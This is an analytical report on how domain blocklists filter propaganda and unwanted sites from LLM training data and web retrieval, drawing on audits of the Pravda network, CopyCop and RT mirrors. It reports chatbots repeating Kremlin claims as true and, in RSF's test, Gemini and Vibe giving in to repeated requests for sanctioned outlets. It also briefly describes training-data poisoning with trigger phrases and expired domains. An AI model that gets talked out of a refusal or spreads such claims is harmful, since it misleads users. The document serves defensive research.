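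The audit does not measure how often the list is wrong about smaller sites. Abadji and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an earlier copy of UT1. Its adult category, which had about 3.7 million entries, matched 32,870 of 52 million French pages. They read the first 100 matches and judged 77 to be pornographic, a precision of 77%. The first 100 pages are not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

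Most of the 23 errors came from sites that did not belong on the list. The researchers suppose that these addresses had once hosted pornography and had since changed hands. Any list whose entries are never removed would have this problem. Deleting old entries would solve only part of it, because a training set may include pages crawled years ago, when the entry was correct. A developer could instead store the dates during which each entry applied and compare them with each page's crawl date.

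Two of the 23 pages came from LGBTQ+ sites. One such site, `tetu.com`, accounted for 1,063 pages, or 3.2% of everything the list had flagged as adult material.

UT1's coverage also looked poor. It flagged 0.06% of the dataset as adult content, but an earlier audit of the same dataset series had found a larger proportion. The comparison is only suggestive because the two figures come from different versions of the dataset. It is consistent, though, with FLUX's finding that word rules still removed pages after the blocklist lookup.

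Inspecting the entries with the most matches finds the few mistakes that remove the most pages, while reading a random sample of removed pages estimates the list's overall precision. The sample should consist of pages rather than entries, so that large sites appear in proportion to the text they would have supplied.

### Choosing coverage over precision

Okazaki and colleagues made the opposite trade-off from Penedo's team. They suspected that UT1 covered Japanese sites poorly, so they added two tests of each site's content. A site went on the blocklist if more than 0.1% of its pages contained the name of a dating site, or if more than 0.5% contained a phrase from the team's list of objectionable expressions. Under the first test, a site with 10,000 pages would be blocked entirely if 11 of them named a dating site.

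The team set these thresholds by hand. They explained in a footnote that they had favoured recall over precision to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models, so the blocklist included many harmless websites.

The filter cut the collection by 6.7%, from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million. It removed 11.5% of the characters, because the removed pages were longer than average. Some of that text came from Wikipedia, which the team blocked because it planned to add a separate copy, and some came from the discussion forum 5ch. The 6.7% therefore does not measure how much harmful or wrongly blocked material there was.

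Further training on the finished collection improved several existing models by 6.6 to 8.1 points on Japanese tests. The collection was evidently useful despite heavy over-blocking, but the models were compared only with their earlier versions, so the gains don't show how a less strict list would have performed. A team with less text to spare might reasonably block less.

A blocklist's coverage can vary by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset made from almost 100 Common Crawl releases, and its pipeline applies one blocklist of adult sites before separating the languages. A developer who does the same should measure coverage in each major language, because good coverage in English or French is weak evidence of good coverage in Japanese.

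### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The lists in these pipelines mostly target pornography, fraud and spam. Penedo and colleagues chose ten UT1 categories, none of which covers state propaganda. Filters that look for repetition or stray symbols will usually let a fluent article through. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), an earlier pipeline from the team behind FLUX, states that its filters do not check facts and may keep misinformation. A developer who wants to exclude a propaganda publisher has to add its addresses to the list.

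DFRLab's April 2026 audit of the Pravda network shows how quickly such a publisher can enter the archive. The network is a large group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages. Common Crawl held 37 articles from its English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find and copy articles quickly.

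Forty thousand pages is still only one page in 50,000 of a single two-billion-page release. DFRLab nevertheless expects the material to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for narrow subjects on which the archive has few other pages, but the lab could not test it because the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

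The lab could test older material, and the model reproduced the RT article about biological laboratories but nothing from Reliable Russian News. Repetition may explain the difference, since models more readily memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and the archive held at least 17 captures of the RT article. Meta may also have filtered out Reliable Russian News. The lab cautions that its method cannot reconstruct a model's training data precisely, and that Llama 3.1 was about two generations behind the leading models at the time of the audit. It chose Llama 3.1 because few large base models are publicly available. A base model only continues a text, whereas a chatbot's further training can hide what it has memorised.

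The RT result also does not show which site the model learned the article from, because it could have learned the same words from a copy on another site. It does show that at least one piece of propaganda got through whatever filtering Meta applied.

A blocklist is well suited to removing the English-language Pravda pages. All 40,000 are under one known domain, `news-pravda.com`, so a single entry removes them. The site exists to republish the network's material, so blocking it removes little else. The developer can also check the archive before training, when pages are still easy to remove.

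Another advantage of an archive is that the addresses in it do not change, even if a publisher later moves to a new domain. Researchers may take months to connect a domain with its operator, but a developer can still apply their findings to old crawls. The research firm CheckFirst maintains a public dashboard that tracks the Pravda network, which gives developers a starting point. A developer can also search Common Crawl's index by address to count the pages from each listed domain before processing the crawl, and can then check that none remain in the finished dataset. If any do, the matching software has a fault.

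Even a small gap in the list could matter. If the developer knew the addresses of 99% of 40,000 unwanted pages, 400 would remain in the training data. DFRLab cites an experiment that Anthropic and two British institutes published in October 2025, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. But those documents taught the models to respond to a secret trigger phrase, so the number does not apply directly to propaganda, which competes with other text on the same subject.

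The audit also found material that would be much harder to remove with a domain blocklist. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a press release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. DFRLab credits the text to PR Newswire, a distribution service that many unrelated organisations use. Blocking CGTN's domain would leave that copy in place, and blocking PR Newswire would also remove other organisations' announcements.

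## Applying a list to web retrieval

A developer filters training data in advance and can inspect what remains before training a model on it. In web retrieval, the software applies the list while a user waits, and nobody reviews the remaining pages before the model writes its answer.

### Where the software can exclude a site

| Point of exclusion | What the software does | What the model can still read |
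|---|---|---|
| Search query | Asks the search service to leave out listed sites | Listed pages that it opens by address |
| Result list | Deletes listed sites from the results | Listed pages that it opens by address |
| Page fetch | Refuses to open listed addresses | Titles and snippets in search results |
| Citations | Deletes links from the finished answer | Everything |

The model can receive different pages depending on whether the query excludes listed sites or the software deletes them from the results. Suppose a search returns ten results, six of them from listed sites. If the software deletes those six, the model gets four. If the query excludes the listed sites, the search service fills the six places with the next pages in its ranking, which may be better or worse. Deleting results, however, lets the software record how many listed sites the search found.

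A model can open a listed page without searching if it remembers the address from training. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading language models could name from memory the page that a search query was meant to find, and the best model was right for 37.5% of this query traffic. Retrieval software should therefore check every address before fetching it, and again after each redirect, since a shortened link can lead to a listed site.

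Hiding a citation changes only what the user sees. The model has already processed the page, and its answer may still repeat the page's claims. Users are then worse off than if the link had stayed, because they can't see or check the source.

Citations can also be missing when nobody has hidden them. In tests for the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced citations. The researchers had to read the text of the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

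A model may ignore a page that appears in its search results. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a project that compares chatbots' answers across languages, found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers in September 2026, and for none of the 98 matching English answers. It warns that these results don't prove that a model read or used the pages. A developer should therefore log searches, page visits and citations separately. Microsoft's *Web search* documentation describes separate log entries for searching and for opening a page, but the latter exists only for Deep Research, a mode for longer investigations.

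### The settings that model providers offer

Developers who build on a commercial model can usually pass a list of domains with each request. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes two kinds of list, one of the only domains that may appear in results and one of domains that must never appear. According to Anthropic, a request that contains both returns an error. An administrator can also set lists for a whole organisation. A single request can narrow the organisation's list but cannot override or extend it, so a programmer on one project can't readmit a site that the organisation has excluded.

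OpenAI's *Web search* documentation says that its current search tool accepts filters, but that an older preview version, still available for existing software, does not. A developer who wants to add a blocklist to an old application may therefore have to switch to the current tool first.

A setting may also fail to work as described. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, or 6%. The developer had used the current tool, written the domains in the correct form and listed fewer than 100 of them. This is one person's report about one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. But anyone can easily repeat the test by blocking some domains, asking questions that would normally lead to them and checking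 whether they appear in the list of sources.

Intermediary software may also lack support for blocklists. Posit, which makes data analysis tools, has a library that connects programmers to several providers' models. Its documentation lists support for blocked domains with Claude and Google but not with OpenAI, although the developer on the forum had sent OpenAI such a list directly. The same developer noticed that a file in OpenAI's own Python library described the setting for allowed domains but not the one for blocked domains.

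Providers also apply lists that developers and users can't edit. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of informal tests in September 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Before fetching a page, the tool sends only the host name to Anthropic, which checks it against a safety blocklist. The check therefore can't distinguish one folder of a site from another. The tool refused to fetch pages from Reddit, the BBC, *The Economist* and *The Verge* without sending those sites a request. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether it excluded the BBC for safety, because the BBC had objected to AI crawlers, or for some other reason.

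OpenAI's Aura safety check can stop ChatGPT's agents from opening a site. In *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*, Taylor (2026) advises site owners who suspect a block to collect server logs and test results and then request a review. Developers need the same information when a page is missing, because their own list, the provider's list or the site itself may have blocked it.

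### A test with 191 excluded sites

The Global Disinformation Index's October 2026 report is a rare test of whether a retrieval blocklist changes a model's answers. The researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

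Those two figures include answers that repeated a claim to question it. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and reported finding no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers varied. Some stated the capture as fact, some attributed it to the ministry with or without a warning, and some said there was no evidence for it. A single changed answer may be due to chance, so anyone testing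 a blocklist should ask each question several times.

The researchers then gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched answers.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Search results included a listed site | 30 of 34 | 1 of 34 |
| Answer agreed with the claim | 10 of 34 (probably) | 13 of 34 (probably) |

The list worked as a filter, removing the sites almost entirely from the search results. The top row counts answers whose search results included a listed site, so it doesn't show how many of the 30 answers used one.

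The report gives the two agreement figures as "10 vs. 13" without labeling them. In the pair of figures just before, the one without the list comes first. If the order is the same here, agreement rose slightly when the list was in use.

In either order, the difference is too small to mean much. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points. The results are consistent with the list causing anything from a 14-point fall in agreement to a 31-point rise. The researchers would have needed roughly 290 answers in each condition to reliably detect a fall from 30% to 20%. The test gives strong evidence that the list changed the search results, but it doesn't show whether the list changed the answers.

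The organisation has licensed exclusion lists to advertising companies, so it has an interest in the remedy it tested. It published a result that does not favour its product, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. The organisation describes exclusion lists as only a partial solution.

The comparison between the two models also suggests that excluding the best-known outlets would not be enough. The researchers never saw Mistral read from TASS, RT or Sputnik, the main Russian state sources, though Claude did. Yet Mistral repeated contested claims about as often as Claude and presented them as true more often. It must have found many of these claims elsewhere, such as on smaller aligned sites or on third-party sites that had picked them up. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the choice of sources mattered.

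### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever an interested party has published. Researchers first applied the idea to search engines, and it also applies to chatbots that use them. The village of Volnoye is an example. Newspapers rarely report that a village has not been captured, so a search for its capture returns mostly pages claiming that it happened.

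Data voids are a likely reason the list of 191 sites had no measurable effect on agreement. A blocklist can remove the pages that fill a void, but it can't supply a reliable one. The search service will then return the next pages in its ranking, and some of those may repeat the same claim. If it finds nothing relevant, the model must rely on its training or on the wording of the question. A question such as "Did Russia take control of Volnoye?" already contains the claim, and a model may accept it.

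The same list may work better on a topic with good coverage. If a search about a major battle returns seven newspaper reports and three pages from listed sites, removing the three leaves the model with seven useful pages. A developer should test well-covered and poorly covered topics separately, since an average would hide the difference.

A blocklist can also help detect a data void. If most of the results for a question come from listed sites, the software can flag that independent coverage is scarce, and the model can include that warning in its answer. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, similarly suggest that search engines could show warnings on such queries and pass the warnings to chatbots that use their results. They also propose that search companies work with news organisations to fill the gaps. This would address the cause, but news organisations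 can't write in advance about every village that might be the subject of a false report.

### Why two audits of the same network disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. NewsGuard attributed the repetition to "grooming", in which an operator floods the web with text so that AI companies will train on it or search engines will retrieve it.

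Alyukov and colleagues found much less in a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were mentioned in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

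These figures and those from two other tests measure different things:

| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts about Kremlin claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same 13 prompts | Referred to a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | 300 prompts about the war, in five languages | Referred to Russian state-controlled outlets | Nearly 20% |
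| Global Disinformation Index | Questions about known data voids | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's scoring failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. This distinction can matter a lot. In the Global Disinformation Index's results, Claude's figure falls from 70% to about 20% when only the claims it presented as true are counted. The critics also say NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules. Without those, outsiders can't rescore the answers to see how far the 33% would fall.

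The prompts explain less of the gap than this criticism suggests. Five of the 13 prompts in the later study came directly from NewsGuard's report. Another five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, some about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Only three covered broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Ten of the 13 were therefore narrow, which should have favoured a high figure.

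Timing could be part of the explanation. The researchers ran their test a month after NewsGuard's report had attracted wide attention, and companies may have corrected their chatbots' answers to the prompts it had made public. The two tests also covered different chatbots, and results varied a lot from one chatbot to another. Gemini supported the false claim in seven of its 52 answers (13.5%) in each city, accounting for 14 of the 21 failures.

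The 416 answers also provide less information than 416 independent answers would. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok differed on whether they supported the claim in only 3% to 4% of cases on average. Asking the same question eight times therefore added little, and the study rests largely on 13 questions and four chatbots. The researchers describe the study as preliminary and their claims as illustrative. All the prompts were in English, and Policy Genome's results suggest that searches in Russian turn up state-linked media more often.

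The evidence for data voids is that only narrow prompts led to Pravda sites. NewsGuard's prompts accounted for 14 of the 34 references and the other narrow prompts for 20. The three broad prompts produced none in 96 answers. The researchers argue that if operators had successfully groomed the models, the references should have appeared for all types of prompt.

This argument is stronger against grooming through training data than against grooming through search. An operator who floods the web will have most success where no reliable page competes, so finding references only on narrow topics is consistent with deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void artificially. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The two sides mostly disagree about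 how often ordinary users run into such gaps. Neither audit can measure this, because the researchers chose the questions themselves.

Copilot produced almost all the references to the Pravda sites, but Gemini gave most of the answers that supported false claims. A developer who blocked the network would have removed most of Copilot's references but left most of the false answers in place. As in the test with 191 sites, how often a chatbot cites listed sites is a poor guide to how often it accepts their claims.

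Blocking would also have removed some pages that chatbots were using to debunk the claims. But of the 30 answers that referred to a Pravda site without supporting a false claim, only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third of the answers with such references presented the site's version among "conflicting reports", which can make an invented story look like an open question. A developer who wants a chatbot to discuss propaganda could keep the pages and attach a warning for the model, but this relies on the model using the warning well.

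NewsGuard has reported much better results from its own data. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports that adding two NewsGuard datasets to commercial models as guardrails "completely eliminated" false claims in answers to prompts about Russian influence operations. The same prompts had produced disinformation in a fifth of the leading chatbots' answers. NewsGuard sells the data, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. The experiment also used the two datasets together, so it can't show what a list of sites would achieve alone.

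### Asking for sanctioned outlets by name

In a simpler test in June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets that the European Union has sanctioned. The requests named the publishers, so the chatbots did not have to recognise a disguised source or judge a claim.

According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), the three chatbots supplied headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts from sanctioned Russian state outlets, and did not always mention the sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that they sometimes did this after opening web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first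 but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused throughout.

RSF regards Meta AI's refusal as proof that a chatbot can comply with the sanctions. It wants the European Commission to investigate whether OpenAI has failed in its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation, and to begin infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would examine them more closely, as Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026) also reports.

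The behaviour of Gemini and Vibe shows the weakness of relying on a model to decide what to exclude. A user can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal, but persistence cannot get past software that removes listed domains from search results and blocks attempts to fetch them. A company that wants to exclude the sanctioned outlets should use such a filter, and it can also have the model tell users why the pages are missing.

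The published results don't show whether the chatbots that complied had no blocklist for these outlets, had an incomplete one or found the material on other sites. A company could find out from its logs. If `rt.com` appears in them, the filter is missing or broken. If only unlisted addresses appear, either the list needs more entries or the chatbot is getting the text from other sites.

RSF's test also can't show how often people come across these outlets by accident, since its testers asked for them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2025 test comes closer, because its prompts were about the war and related topics. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly one in five answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. Some prompts were deliberately biased, so this figure may also be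 higher than ordinary users would see.

Testers should use the same product as the users they want to protect. When the think tank Demos found models citing a sanctioned outlet, OpenAI and Mistral replied that raw models behave differently from their finished products, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The objection is reasonable if the company applies its blocklist only in the finished product. But developers who build on the raw model need to know how the raw model behaves.

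### When reliable sites refuse AI crawlers

The pages that remain after filtering also depend on which publishers allow AI crawlers. A site can use a `robots.txt` file to ask crawlers not to collect some or all of its pages. A study summarised in The Living Library's *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that the share of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Misinformation sites blocked them less often, and the gap widened over time.

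Suppose ten pages discuss a subject, eight on reputable sites and two on propaganda sites. If five of the reputable sites block the search crawler and both propaganda sites allow it, the propaganda share rises from 20% (two of ten pages) to 40% (two of five). A blocklist could remove the two propaganda pages, but the model would then have only three of the original ten. If a subject has only one or two reliable pages, refusals can create a data void even though good coverage exists.

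The 60% figure probably overstates the effect on retrieval, because a publisher can refuse one use of its pages and allow another. In *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, Fox (2026) distinguishes four uses: training, indexing for web search, answers built from a search index, and pages fetched at a user's request. A newspaper that blocks only training crawlers can still appear in a chatbot's searches. Most programs that fetch pages at a user's request ignore `robots.txt`, so a publisher that wants to keep them out has to set its server to reject them.

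Some sites do this. In Saxton's tests, CNN returned an error code meaning "unavailable for legal reasons" to Claude and a normal page to an ordinary request. The *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and Quora challenged automated requests to prove that they came from a real browser. Saxton concluded that Claude had usually not read the pages it was asked to. These were small tests of one product over two days, but they show why a developer should also measure how many reliable sites a model can reach, since a blocklist may work well while the model answers from the few pages it can still reach.

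When a publisher blocks retrieval, a longer blocklist won't help, but developers can license the publisher's articles or ask for access. They can also tell the user when a relevant page could not be opened. If the model receives only a notice that a page is missing, its answer may present the publisher's refusal as a lack of evidence.

### What removal costs

Removing sites from retrieval can also make a search tool worse at finding pages that people want. *Octen-WebGR* offers a way to measure this loss. The system is a language model that answers a search query with two numbers, which together identify one of 201 million web pages. A table translates the numbers into an address, and the software lets the model choose only combinations in the table. Deleting an entry therefore removes that page from all results without further training, and restoring the entry makes the page available again.

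Xu and colleagues tested the system on navigational searches, in which people want one particular page. They treated the page that most users had clicked as the right answer and measured how often the system ranked it first. Removing 2.6% of the addresses lowered this rate from 59.6% to 58.7%, a loss of about 1.5% of the correct top results. Because this loss is smaller than 2.6%, it suggests that people looked for the removed pages somewhat less often than for others.

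The loss of 0.9 percentage points can include intended removals as well as mistakes, because the test counts a search as a failure whenever the desired page is missing, even if the developer meant to remove it. To measure over-blocking alone, a developer would have to look at the failed searches and separate the pages removed by mistake from those removed on purpose.

Removing a page by mistake may also have different effects when a chatbot answers questions. Someone who wants a bank's login page needs that exact page, but a question about interest rates has many possible sources, so removing one may do no harm. If a topic has only one reliable page, removing it could leave the model with only unreliable sources.

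## New names, new addresses and mirror copies

A blocklist can miss a publisher it once caught if the publisher changes its domain. In 2019 the founders of YourNewsWire, which many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, moved it from `yournewswire.com` to `newspunch.com`. They blamed Facebook's fact-checking for their lost revenue, according to Carragher, Williams and Carley's *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024). A list with only the old domain would have let through everything they published after the move.

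### How entries stop matching

A rule for a registered domain should also cover any new subdomain, but software that compares only exact host names will miss it. Maristany de las Casas and Reyes (2025), in *The achilles’ heel of EU’s media sanctions*, found that one of Germany's three largest internet providers blocked `rtde.world`, a mirror domain with a copy of RT's German edition, but let users open `gegenzensur.rtde.world` and `fromrussiawithlove.rtde.world`.

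Some operators use one of their domain names as a subdomain of another. CopyCop, a covert Russian network that runs invented news sites filled with AI-written articles, has one at `actualitespourtous.fr.expressactus.fr`. The registered domain here is `expressactus.fr`, so a rule for `actualitespourtous.fr` does not match the address. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) dates the practice to March 2025 and describes it as a way to keep a copy online if the original is taken down. About a quarter of the roughly 140 French addresses in the report are copies of this kind. They all sit under domains that are also on the list, so about 100 rules for registered domains would cover all the French addresses.

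CopyCop also used `insider.eu.com`. Unrelated customers can register names under `eu.com`, as they can under `co.uk`, so the blocklist entry for this site has to include all three parts.

An operator can change the name and the content along with the address. When Czech authorities blocked Sputnik's Czech edition in 2022, it sent its readers to the Telegram channel neČT24. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia’s successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026) reports that the channel and a website, 42TČen, openly present themselves as its successors. In August 2023 the Czech domain registry blocked `42tcen.cz` because its owner had supplied too little information. The site now uses `42tcen.com`, which is registered in Serbia and hosted in Bulgaria, with name servers in the United States, so no single country can easily take it down.

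For most of 2023, 42TČen published about 225 stories a month, some of them copied from Russian sites. It then switched to interviews with Czech and Slovak politicians and commentators. DFRLab examined 777 articles from January 2024 to February 2026 and found only ten that referred to Russian sources, nine of them from the first month. A developer who wants to exclude sanctioned outlets must decide whether to list a site because of who started it, even if it no longer republishes the outlet's material.

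Entries can also outlive the sites they describe. Carragher and colleagues checked four unmaintained lists of unreliable sites that others had published between 2017 and 2019. On three of them, only 35% to 44% of the domains still led to a working site. The rest were dead or up for sale. If someone buys such a domain for an unrelated purpose, the old entry blocks the new site by mistake.

A buyer can also exploit a lapsed domain's good reputation. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets. The datasets contained only the images' addresses, so anyone who downloaded the images later would have received whatever the new owner had put there. A blocklist is little help against this, because the domain was harmless when the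 dataset's makers collected its address. Common Crawl stores the text itself, so a new owner can affect only later releases.

### The RT Deutsch mirrors

Maristany de las Casas and Reyes, who work with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested access to copies of RT Deutsch shortly before Germany's election of 23 February 2025. They found 20 mirror domains and 11 subdomains in links shared by German-speaking pro-Kremlin communities. Registration records and server addresses confirmed that the 20 domains belonged to RT. They then tried to open all 31 addresses through Germany's four largest internet providers, using an ordinary connection.

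| Provider | Addresses reachable, of 31 |
|---|---|
| At least one of the three largest | 17 |
| All of the three largest | 13 |
| Fourth largest | 31 |

Each of the three largest providers therefore let through 13 to 17 of the addresses. All three blocked the other 14, so their lists included many mirrors. The fourth provider, with about 17% of users, did not even block RT Deutsch's original sites.

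RT had registered all 13 of the widely reachable addresses between 31 July 2023 and 24 September 2024. Maristany de las Casas and Reyes infer that the providers had not yet added these addresses to their lists. This is plausible, but "recently registered" is generous, since the newest was almost five months old by the time of the test and the oldest about 18 months old. Some may have stayed unused for a while after registration, which would have left the providers less time to find them.

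The other four reachable addresses were subdomains with a registration date of April 2022. Providers had almost three years to find them, so faulty matching is the more likely reason they were still reachable, as with `rtde.world`.

### Two networks that keep adding addresses

The Pravda network has changed its addresses several times. In February 2024 VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a wider group of sites that it called Portal Kombat. It had at least 193 sites, according to The Insider's *France reveals another Russian propaganda network spreading Kremlin fakes to Western audiences*, but only five used the Pravda name and targeted Western countries. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) reports that this smaller group grew from five addresses to 59 by June 2024 and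 182 by February 2025.

| Format | Example | Addresses by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate domain | `pravda-fr.com` | 37 |
| Country code as subdomain | `fr.news-pravda.com` | 40 |
| Country, language or other name as subdomain | `france.news-pravda.com` | 91 |
| Language and country codes as subdomain | `hu-hu.news-pravda.com` | 6 |
| Other | `moldova-news.com` | 8 |

Some of the 182 addresses lead to the same site, so they represent only 97 different sites. One rule for `news-pravda.com` would cover 137 of the addresses, and the other 45 would need up to 45 more rules. The operators' move to a single domain made the network much easier to block.

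A blocklist compiled before the Pravda network moved to `news-pravda.com` would have missed the new domain. The network's operators registered it on 23 May 2024, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” tries a new route* (2024). EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, had published an investigation of the older domains a month earlier. It reported the new one on 6 June, two weeks after registration.

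A developer who blocked every domain containing "pravda" to anticipate such moves would also block many unrelated publications that use the word, which is Russian for "truth". One of them, `pravda.org.pl`, is a fact-checking organisation in EDMO's own network. Even the narrower pattern `pravda-` followed by two letters would match `pravda-tv.com`, which belongs to somebody else.

The most recent count, in CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), covers 15 million articles collected by 28 October 2026 from 88 websites in 47 languages. CheckFirst counts websites, while the earlier figure of 182 was for addresses, so the lower number does not mean that the network halved. The sites published 6.8 million articles in 2025, about 18,600 a day, and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, about 17,300 a day. Output stayed roughly level even though the European Union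 sanctioned TigerWeb, the company behind the network, in July 2025.

CopyCop is a harder problem because it registers many separate domains. Recorded Future, a security company, attributes to it more than 300 websites created between January and September 2025. They include 94 aimed at Germany's election, 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 posing as American ones. Recorded Future (2024) found that the network had registered 120 sites between 10 and 12 May 2024. Those registrations began just after the company's first public report on CopyCop, though the timing may be a coincidence. No single rule would cover these sites, so a blocklist compiler has to find and list almost every one.

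### What a delay costs

Suppose a site publishes at a steady rate for *T* days and a blocklist starts excluding it after *L* days. The list can catch at most 1 − *L*/*T* of the site's output as it is published, and none if *L* is at least *T*.

| Days the site publishes (*T*) | Days until the list excludes it (*L*) | Most the list can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 0% |
| 30 | 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 25 | 17% |
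| 365 | 10 | 97% |
| 365 | 150 | 59% |

*L* is the whole time from the site's first article to a working block. An investigator may find a site after ten days, but if the developer loads the updated list 15 days later, *L* is 25. For a site that lasts a month, the extra 15 days reduce the maximum from 67% to 17%. Loading updates daily takes very little work and might help more than a better way of finding sites.

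By this formula, blocklists work better against long-lived sites. EDMO identified `news-pravda.com` two weeks after it was registered, and the domain has now been in use for more than two years. A developer who blocked it as soon as EDMO identified it could have stopped over 98% of its output, assuming it published at a steady rate. A delay of 150 days, about the age of the newest RT Deutsch mirror in the German test, would let through two-fifths of a year's articles.

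Sites don't always publish at a steady rate. CopyCop often registers domains in batches and leaves them dormant, or fills them with rewritten news, until it needs them for a particular story. Recorded Future identified the 35 American sites in April 2025, at least two months after their registration on 29 January. By September only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared in social media posts. A list that included all 35 in April would have been in time to block any later story on the other 29. If a site carries only one story that matters, an average over the site's life is a poor measure of whether the list blocked that story in time.

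Dormant sites can also get past a rule that keeps every recently registered domain out of search results for, say, 30 days. The rule would stop a mirror that its operator used immediately, but not one left unused for two months, and it would also exclude legitimate new sites. It would miss new subdomains too, because they have no registration date of their own. American Sunlight Project notes that a registration lookup for any Pravda subdomain returns the date for `news-pravda.com`.

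Delays in listing a site matter most for retrieval, because a chatbot may read an article within hours of publication, and a later listing can't correct the answer it gave. Developers filtering training data have more time. If a site publishes for seven days and is listed after ten, a retrieval filter catches none of its fresh output, but a developer who filters a crawl a month later can remove every page, even if the site has disappeared. The developer will miss only sites that nobody has found by then.

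Retrieval and training blocklists therefore need different maintenance. A retrieval list can drop a dead domain, which also avoids blocking a future owner. A training list should keep the domain as a dated entry, because the archive may still contain its pages.

### Finding the successors

Replacement sites are easiest to find when the operator advertises them. A publisher that wants to keep its readers often redirects the old address to the new one, as the Pravda network did with its original domains. Software can visit every listed domain each day and record where it leads. Publishers also announce new addresses on social media. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Catch Me If EU Can* examined links posted in 2024 by official RT and Sputnik accounts in seven languages and found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts or podcasts. These methods fail when an operator hides the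 connection between the old site and the new one.

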